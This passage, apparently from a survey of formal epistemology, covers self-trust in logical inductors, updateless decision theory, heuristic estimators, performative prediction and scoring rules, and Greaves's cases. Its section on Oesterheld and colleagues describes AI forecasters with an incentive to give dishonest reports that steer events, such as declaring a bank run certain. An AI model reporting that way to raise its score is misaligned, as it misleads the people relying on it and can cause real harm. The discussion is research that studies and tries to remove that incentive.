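If w could only be 0 or 1, the left side would be the credence that both φₙ is true and the later price is high, and Eₙ(w) would be the credence that the later price is high. Dividing by Eₙ(w) would give threshold self-deference, which means that if an agent supposes its later credence in a claim will be above some threshold, its present credence on that supposition should be at least about that threshold. For example, an agent may think φ unlikely today, but on the supposition that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident of φ, its credence should be at least about 0.95.

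The theorem follows from a stronger result about averages. For any weight w between 0 and 1 that the agent can efficiently calculate from its prices up to the later day,

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≈ Eₙ(R(φₙ) × w).

The trade is the same as before, except that the trader deals in w shares instead of one. Wherever the ramp gives positive weight, R(φₙ) is above pₙ, so the right side is at least pₙ × Eₙ(w). The insane later self fails this test at a threshold of ½ because φ is false whenever the later price is high, which makes the left side of the self-trust inequality 0 while the right side is ½ × ½ = 0.25.

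### Why the threshold has to be gradual

Now let Gₙ be true exactly when its later price is below ½. Suppose the present self thinks that this price is equally likely to be 0.4999999 or 0.5000001. Gₙ is true in the first case and false in the second. The self-trust inequality then depends on how the weight treats these two prices:

| Weight | At 0.4999999 | At 0.5000001 | Left side | Right side |
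|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ramp from 0.5 to 0.502 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.0000125 |
| Ramp from 0.499 to 0.501 | 0.49995 | 0.50005 | 0.249975 | 0.2495 |

The sharp cut-off selects exactly the prices that make Gₙ false, so the inequality fails badly. A ramp that starts at ½ gives those prices almost no weight, and the small remaining shortfall disappears as the later price approaches ½. A ramp that starts slightly lower gives nearly equal weight to prices just above and just below ½, so it averages over cases where Gₙ is true and where it is false, and the inequality holds.

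*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls the sharp version of the theorem "false and undesirable". If the present self supposes that the later credence is exactly ½, it has information that the later self lacked when it set that credence, and it should use it to do better. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, an inductor's credence in Gₙ is very low conditional on the later credence being exactly ½, and roughly ½ conditional on the later credence being extremely close to ½.

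The ramp makes the theorem weak when Eₙ(w) is small, as the middle row of the table shows. There, the left side divided by Eₙ(w) is 0, far below the threshold of ½, but this is consistent with the theorem because both sides of the inequality are tiny. The same thing can happen with ordinary sentences. If an agent thinks it very unlikely that it will ever be confident of φ, both sides are close to zero, and the theorem hardly limits what the agent believes on the supposition that it will be. An inductor that learns of its own future belief in falling eggplants could therefore do as Elga recommends and conclude that something has gone wrong with it.

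### Guarantees without a date

All these theorems concern what happens as n grows, and none gives a useful estimate of how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it an inductor, so every theorem would still hold if its prices for the first million days were random numbers. The theorems also concern patterns across infinitely many sentences. On any given day, an inductor may not yet have learned how a particular sentence relates to its own prices, and its credence in that sentence can be badly wrong.

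An agent therefore cannot use the self-trust theorem to conclude that it should defer to tomorrow's credence in the sentence it is considering now, unless it knows that today is late enough for the guarantee to hold. The theorem shows that an agent can trust its later reasoning about an endless series of claims, including reversing ones, without being exploitable, but it does not show that an agent with a short history is unreasonable to doubt itself. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses computing resources inefficiently and its guarantees take effect slowly.

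### Suppositions that nothing ever settles

Agents often need to know what their later selves would think if some further claim ψ were true. Suppose an agent is choosing between two actions, and the result of each depends on what its later self will do. It would be convenient if the agent could assume

Eₙ(R(φ) | ψ) ≈ Pₙ(φ | ψ).

Supposing ψ is true, the agent's expected later credence in φ would then match its present credence in φ. An attempted proof relied on a property like this to argue that an agent built on a logical inductor would keep its decision rule.

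The property does not always hold. Let φ and ψ both be the claim that a certain digit of π is odd, and suppose the later self will not have calculated the digit. On the supposition that the digit is odd, the present self is certain that it is odd but expects its later credence to be ½.

The difficulty disappears if the later self is sure to have settled ψ by then. If the present self supposes that the digit is odd, it then expects the later self to be certain of that too. The proof attempt used this restriction because its suppositions were about which action the agent would take, and the agent would soon see what it had done. Even with the restriction, the attempt's author thought conditional trust very plausible but had no proof that logical inductors achieve it.

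Conditional trust may fail permanently even when ψ is true, because an inductor never gets feedback on some truths. If the theorem prover's axioms can neither prove nor refute ψ, the inductor's price for ψ never approaches 0 or 1, however long it runs. The self-trust theorem avoids this problem because its condition concerns the later price, which the later self can always look up.

### Trusting one's later choices

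An agent can defer to its later credences and still disapprove of its later choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of choices: one self trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other self when given the opportunity. The paper uses a problem called counterfactual mugging to show how an agent can trust its later credences but not its later choices. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

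Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After the coin lands heads, the agent correctly believes this, and paying now looks like a pure loss. Under the standard decision theories, it should refuse. The earlier self finds no fault in the later self's credences, but would still force the later self to pay if it could.

Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the response to its present observation that has the highest expected payoff according to its initial credences, so it pays the $10. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at the start. Such an agent has no reason to modify itself, as long as its payoff depends only on how it behaves. But we learn little about trust from this result, because the agent has no later decisions to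 trust. A result about an agent that cannot predict what its later self will choose would be more informative.

The other version of the theory chooses each response separately, which can leave an agent unable to coordinate with itself. Suppose experimenters ask an agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erase its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent knows which turn it is. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its chance of pressing green on the other turn is less than ⅓, pressing red looks better on this turn. It would then benefit from being able to force itself to press green on the other turn.

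Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of the second kind never strictly prefers to modify itself under these assumptions:

- each modification changes a single choice and cannot trigger further modifications;
- the payoff depends on what the agent does, not on whether a modification made it do so;
- the agent is certain that its other choices will follow its decision rule;
- it faces no coordination problem like the one with the buttons;
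- if it supposes that its later self will take whichever action has the highest expected payoff, it expects at least as much as it would from any particular action it could name.

The proof compares modifying the later self with leaving it alone. Forcing a later action is worth the same as having the later self take that action freely, which is worth no more than the best later action. By the last assumption, the agent expects at least as much from whatever its rule says is best as from the best action it can name. Since the agent is certain that its later self will follow the rule anyway, it gains nothing by modifying that self.

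The last and most demanding assumption is that the agent never underestimates how good its later choice will be, though it doesn't have to predict that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A player with limited time to calculate can easily be less confident in "the best move I find" than in a strong move she has already seen. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption almost defeats the purpose of having an agent that cannot predict its later choices. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 theorem would allow this without contradiction, but only for an uncomputable agent.

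Logical induction would provide a computable agent, but it fits badly with an updateless decision rule because an inductor comes to trust its later credences, while the rule relies on the inductor's initial ones, which could be almost anything. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act on its later credences unless it has a good reason not to, but they do not yet know how to achieve this for credences that change through calculation.

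Size creates another problem. The agent must plan for every list of prices it might later have, but a sentence that describes a complete list is too long to have a price in that list. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished solution keeps an inductor's prices for short sentences and adds a rule for the long ones. If q is a possible list of prices for a later day, then

P(φ | the later list is q) = q(φ).

This complete deference still allows modesty here, because the claim that the list is q is too long to have a price in q. But reversing sentences can be short. Suppose q gives ½ to a sentence that is true exactly when its price on that later day is below ½. The rule then requires a credence of ½ in the sentence, even though the sentence is false if the list is q. The construction permits this because it requires coherence only for relations that depend on "and", "or" and "not", and showing that the sentence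 is false also takes arithmetic.

Eisenstat also requires today's price for each sentence to be the average of tomorrow's possible prices. An agent can meet this condition by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Its deference is then trivial, like that of any agent certain of its own probability. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an inductor's prices change, and they conclude that the construction needs more constraints.

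### Estimators that cannot predict their own errors

An inductor learns to trust its later credences because traders would otherwise profit from its mistakes. One could instead require from the start that an estimator make no predictable mistakes. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) explores this requirement for a hypothetical program that estimates mathematical quantities. The program receives an expression Y and a set Π of arguments about it, and outputs est(Y | Π), its best guess based only on those arguments.

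For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Before calculating anything, an agent should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate of Y should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 should bring it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate should be the correct answer, 78.

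Alignment Research Center's *Research update*, a summary of the paper, gives the simplest form of the requirement: est(Y − est(Y | Π) | Π) should be 0. If the program expected its estimate to be too low, it should already have raised it. Christiano and colleagues propose two stronger conditions. The first, iterated estimation, is

est(est(Y | Π) | Π′) = est(Y | Π′)

whenever Π includes every argument in Π′. Before considering the proof about √101, the program should estimate that its answer afterwards will be 90. This resembles the theorem that an inductor expects no change in its credence, with a larger set of arguments taking the place of a later day.

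Like that theorem, iterated estimation is compatible with an insane later self. The second condition, error orthogonality, excludes it:

est((Y − est(Y | Π)) × est(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π includes every argument in Π₁ and Π₂. The program's error in estimating Y should be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity X from the same arguments or fewer. Suppose X is the sixth digit of √101, and the program still answers 90 after receiving a proof of what X is. Someone who hadn't seen the proof would expect 90 to be too low if X is high and too high if X is low. The average of the error times X would be 8.25, not 0, so the program should have used X to improve its answer.

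For the insane later self, let Y be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, so that the later estimate is 1 − Y. The error times the later estimate is 0 if φ is true and −1 if it is false. This product averages −½, so error orthogonality fails.

Both conditions have a serious weakness because they concern the program's estimates of its own output. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting expressions of the form est(Y | Π) and outputting est(Y | Π′), without being any better at estimation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether additional requirements, such as never contradicting a proof, would prevent this. The conditions are also little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the program's own code.

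To avoid these problems, Christiano and colleagues try using the actual average of the program's errors over many similar expressions, instead of the program's opinion of those errors. An estimator is accurate with respect to a quantity X if its error times X averages zero, so adding a multiple of X to every estimate would not reduce the average squared error. For example, suppose the expressions have the form 2a + 3b, where a and b vary independently around 0. An estimator that always answers 3b is right on average, and its errors are uncorrelated with its answers. But it isn't accurate with respect to a, because adding 2a would eliminate its errors.

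Linear regression can produce accurate estimators, but Christiano and colleagues found obstacles in both cases they studied. The first case was estimating the average product of several normally distributed quantities that may be correlated. They proved that computing an accurate linear estimator here is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, which probably has no efficient algorithm. Approximate accuracy is feasible under some assumptions, but they left the general case open.

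The second case was the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. Regression on three simple quantities gives an accurate estimator, but it sometimes outputs a negative number for a matrix whose entries are all positive, even though the permanent of such a matrix must be positive. A more natural estimator built from the same quantities avoids this mistake but isn't accurate. So an estimator can have no predictable bias with respect to the chosen quantities and still give an obviously wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed. They still think a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they have not found a satisfactory way to make that requirement precise.

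## Treating the reported probability as a choice

The responses so far concern what an agent can learn from its own reported probability. If a claim's truth depends on that number, the agent can also ask which number would be best to report, given its consequences. Let f(r) be the chance that the claim is true if the agent reports r. This chance is constant for a claim about the weather, but it varies with r when the claim's truth depends on the report. A fixed point is a number r for which f(r) = r.

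### Promotion and Leap

Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013) examines cases of this kind, where the number is the agent's own credence. One of them, Promotion, is the original version of the case of Alice and her insecure boss, which Campbell-Moore adapted to resemble G. In Promotion, if Alice's credence that she will get the promotion is r, her chance of getting it is 1 − r. A credence of 0.8, for example, would leave her with a chance of 0.2. The only fixed point is ½, where her credence equals her chance.

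In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is r, his chance of success is also r. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point.

One way to choose a number is to minimise the expected squared error, counting the effect of the number on the claim:

E(r) = f(r) × (1 − r)² + (1 − f(r)) × r².

In Promotion, the expected squared error is (1 − r)³ + r³, or 1 − 3r + 3r². It is lowest at the fixed point, r = ½, where it equals ¼. In Leap, it is r(1 − r), which is highest at ½ and zero at both 0 and 1. Greaves feels pulled in two directions about Leap. Any credence Bob has will match his chance of success, so none seems mistaken, but only 0 or 1 can match what actually happens. Accuracy also gives him no reason to prefer 1 to 0, since certainty that he will fall is as accurate as certainty that he will get across.

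### When the most accurate report is not a fixed point

Suppose a critic publishes the probability that a new play will sell out. If she publishes r, the chance of selling out is f(r) = ¼ + r/4, which rises from ¼ at r = 0 to ½ at r = 1. The published probability equals the actual chance only at the fixed point, r = ⅓, where her expected squared error is 2/9, or about 0.222. But if she publishes ¼, the chance is 0.3125 and her expected squared error is about 0.219, the lowest she can achieve.

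The expected error has two parts:

E(r) = (r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r)).

The first part measures how far the report is from the chance it produces. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when the chance is ½. Publishing ¼ raises the critic's first part by about 0.004. It also discourages some of the audience, which makes the outcome more predictable and lowers the second part by about 0.007.

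| Case | f(r) | Fixed points | Best report | Chance after the best report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1 − r | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Leap | r | Every number | 0 or 1 | Same as the report |
| The critic | ¼ + r/4 | ⅓ | ¼ | 0.3125 |
| G | 1 if r is below ½, otherwise 0 | None | ½ | 0 |

For G, the best report is the one Caie's accuracy argument recommends.

The critic's dishonesty is typical. Where f is smooth, calculus gives a condition that any best report strictly between 0 and 1 must meet:

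r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − ½),

where f′(r) is the rate at which the chance changes with the report. The left side is zero at a fixed point, so a fixed point can be best only if it is ½ or if small changes to the report there have no effect on the chance. The critic's fixed point is ⅓ and her influence is ¼, so she does better by moving away from it.

### Paying forecasters who affect the outcome

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability she reports and the outcome. It is strictly proper if she can maximize her expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. The negative squared error is one such score. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on these rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

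Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop this assumption. They are interested in AI systems that only answer questions, which might seem safer than systems that pursue goals. They count a report as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes after she makes it. Their main negative result extends the critic's case to every smooth, strictly proper rule. If f is a smooth function drawn at random under fairly mild assumptions, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

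Their example of a bank run shows that the incentive can do harm. A newspaper publishes a probability r that a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Squared error ranks some possible reports as follows:

| Reported probability of a run | Resulting chance | Expected squared error |
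|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A report of 1 gets the best score, so a forecaster who cared only about her score would announce that a run was certain. That announcement would make a run about 95 per cent likely, even though she could have honestly reported 10 per cent.

How dishonest the best report can be depends on the forecaster's influence. For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a bound that matches the condition above. If changing the report changes the chance by at most L times as much, the best report is within L/2 of the chance it produces. With L = 0.1, it is off by at most 5 percentage points. They also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated linear functions in place of f. With each list of five probabilities treated as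 a point in space, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. They chose these functions for convenience, so the figure is little guide to how much influence real forecasters have.

With only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as we like. Let A(r) be the score an honest forecaster expects when the chance is r and her report has no influence. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the gap r − f(r) is

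f′(r) × A′(r)/A″(r),

where A′ is the slope of A and A″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If A(r) is the exponential function e^(Kr), the ratio A′/A″ is 1/K, and a large K makes the gap tiny.

Keeping the gap small makes the incentives very uneven. To keep it below 0.01 when L is ½, K has to be 50. The same small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the chance is ⅔ as when it is ½. A human forecaster would have to be paid a great deal for care in one range and almost nothing in another, and an AI system trained this way might learn to predict well only where errors lower its score a lot. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of defect. They also prove that, for three outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. When influence is small, the unavoidable gap is at least proportional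 to it.

The exponential rule also rewards some fixed points more than others. In the bank example, it rewards a report near 0.9 far more than one near 0.1, so the forecaster gives an almost honest report that still causes a run. Replacing e^(Kr) with e^(−Kr) favors the low report instead, but whoever sets the rule must then know in advance which end of the scale is better.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found the same incentive to manipulate events in a more restricted model with two outcomes, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes it in that model. The 2025 paper on conditional forecasts extends scoring rules to predictions conditional on further information. This can help if we know how a forecast affects the outcome. If the newspaper can cause a run only by changing how much money depositors withdraw on Monday, the chance of a run given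 Monday's withdrawals doesn't depend on what the newspaper printed.

Another approach stops the forecaster from optimising her influence. She works out the chance that her current report produces, treats that chance as given, and chooses the best report for it. If that is the report she already has, it is called performatively stable. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points. If the critic starts at 0.9 and repeatedly replaces her report with the chance it produces, she moves to 0.475, then 0.369, then 0.342, and approaches ⅓. Alice would alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 this way, but would reach ½ with smaller steps. Bob would stay wherever he started.

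Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also settle close to fixed points if each trader has little weight, because no trader can gain much by moving the price to influence the event. Where there are several fixed points, which one these methods reach depends on accidents such as the starting point. This removes the incentive to prefer a bank run, but a bank run can still happen.

### Choosing among self-consistent beliefs

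Abram Demski's fixed-point decision theory (2023), or FixDT, makes that choice deliberately. An agent that uses it starts with a function b instead of a set of credences. Given any complete set of credences p, the function returns the probabilities that the agent thinks would be correct if it held p. The agent then follows two rules:

1. Its credences must be a fixed point, so that b(p) = p.
2. Among the fixed points, it must choose the one with the highest expected utility.

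Any credence Bob has satisfies the first rule. If he wants to get across, the second rule requires him to be certain that he will. Alice must settle on ½ however much she wants the promotion, and the critic must report ⅓.

For G, the obvious b jumps from 1 to 0 at ½. Demski rules out such jumps by requiring b to be continuous, which by Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. The agent can still approximate the jump by believing that the chance of G falls linearly from 1 to 0 as its credence rises from 0.49 to 0.51. It then has credence ½ in G. Demski defends continuity as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself, so FixDT handles G by making that knowledge imprecise, much as the 2013 reflection principle does.

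FixDT could in principle replace ordinary decisions too. Suppose engineers wire a robot so that its motor starts whenever the robot's credence that the motor will start is above ¾. Certainty that the motor will start and certainty that it won't are both fixed points, so the robot can control the motor by choosing what to believe, without a separate list of possible actions.

It is hard for the robot to learn which beliefs are self-fulfilling. Suppose that a credence of 0.9 in a project's success would give it a 0.9 chance of succeeding, and a credence of 0.1 would give it a 0.1 chance. Suppose the robot also considers a false theory, on which the chance is always halfway between its credence and 0.1. On this theory, a credence of 0.9 produces a chance of only 0.5, and 0.1 is the only credence that matches the chance it produces. If the robot gives the false theory enough weight, it will settle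 at 0.1. The true and false theories predict the same chance at that credence, so nothing the robot observes will correct the mistake.

Demski thinks an agent may be able to learn fixed points that attract nearby credences. Suppose 0.9 is a fixed point. If a credence of 0.85 produces a chance of 0.88, experience will pull the agent up towards 0.9. If it produces a chance of 0.8, experience will push the agent further away. But attracting fixed points can be much worse than repelling ones. Demski imagines a news network that honestly forecasts the number of bank runs each week and finds that slightly more occur than it predicts. When it raises its forecasts to correct the error, the higher forecasts cause still more runs. The network could cut its forecasts by 10 per cent, but readers who noticed would scale them back up, and the published figures would no longer be its probabilities.

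### Buying accuracy with a false belief

Greaves's most troublesome case, Imps, involves several claims at once. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a chance of 1 − x/2 of coming out to play.

The best Emily can do about the ten is to match that chance, so her expected total squared error is

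(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x².

If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and her total error is 2.5, all of it from the ten children in the summerhouse, who each have a 50% chance of coming out. If she convinces herself that nobody is in front of her, her error about the child she can see is 1, the maximum, but the other ten are certain to come out, so the total falls to 1. With squared error, denying what she sees lowers the total as long as there are at least five children in the summerhouse. Other measures of accuracy may need a different example, but Greaves's challenge applies to any of them. It seems plainly irrational for Emily to deny what she sees, yet choosing credences for their overall accuracy requires it.

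The critic accepts a similar but smaller bribe, since she misjudges the play's chances to make them easier to predict. FixDT rules out both bribes. The visible child is there whatever Emily believes, so a credence of 0 is not a fixed point, and Emily must have credence 1 in that child and ½ in each of the others. But how well Rule 2 works depends on the agent's goals, because the rule doesn't stop an agent with accurate beliefs from changing the world to make it easier to predict. Suppose ten onlookers will each toss a coin if Bob gets across, and will go home if he falls. If Bob wanted only to be accurate about his jump and about which coins will land heads, then under FixDT he should be certain that he will fall. He would then have no error, but if he got across, his expected error on the coins would be 2.5.

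In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr argues that anyone who wants to derive the rules of rational belief from the aim of accuracy faces a dilemma. If we count the effects of adopting a set of credences, as ordinary decision theory would and as Caie does, we lose the usual argument for coherence. If we ignore those effects, we have to explain in what sense the recommended credences are a means to accuracy.

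Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend ignoring a belief's effects on the world by separating the belief from the act of adopting it. An act is good if it changes the world in a way we want, while a belief is good if it fits the world, whether or not it helped to make the world that way. They take this contrast from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a shopper and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes, and she should correct them.

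On this account, an agent is irrational if, given the world as its evidence shows it to be, it should regard some other credences as more accurate than its own. If Emily takes the bribe, she should regard a state that also recognises the visible child as more accurate than hers, even though adopting that state would change what the other children do. Bob is rational whatever his credence. Alice is rational only at ½, because at any other credence x she knows that her chance is 1 − x and should regard that number as more accurate. A rational credence on this account must therefore be a fixed point in all these cases, and the critic's ¼ is irrational as a credence.

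Konek and Levinstein add that adopting a belief is an act like any other. Building a particle collider or reading your sister's diary could also make you more accurate, but declining to do so doesn't make your beliefs irrational. They reply to Carr's objection by arguing that rational belief is a means to accuracy only in the right way, by fitting beliefs to the world. They give the example of a man who buys his partner socks and gives her a pill that makes her want them. He has matched the gift to her desires more reliably than someone who pays attention to what she wants, but that doesn't make him good at choosing gifts.

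This account convincingly explains what is wrong with Emily's belief, but it leaves Alice with no acceptable credence in the version of Promotion that resembles G, because any credence she has gives her reason to prefer another. Konek and Levinstein accept that she is irrational whatever she believes. They compare her to someone choosing between two buttons rigged so that whichever one she prefers pays less, and they blame the world for such dilemmas. A critic could reply that if no credence is permitted, calling Alice irrational doesn't identify anything she could correct.

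Their distinction is easier to apply when the report and the credence can differ. The critic can publish ¼ while believing that the chance is 0.3125. Whether she should publish ¼ then depends on honesty and consequences, and her belief is accurate either way. Similarly, an agent that can separate its report from its credence can report ½ for G while correctly believing that G is false.
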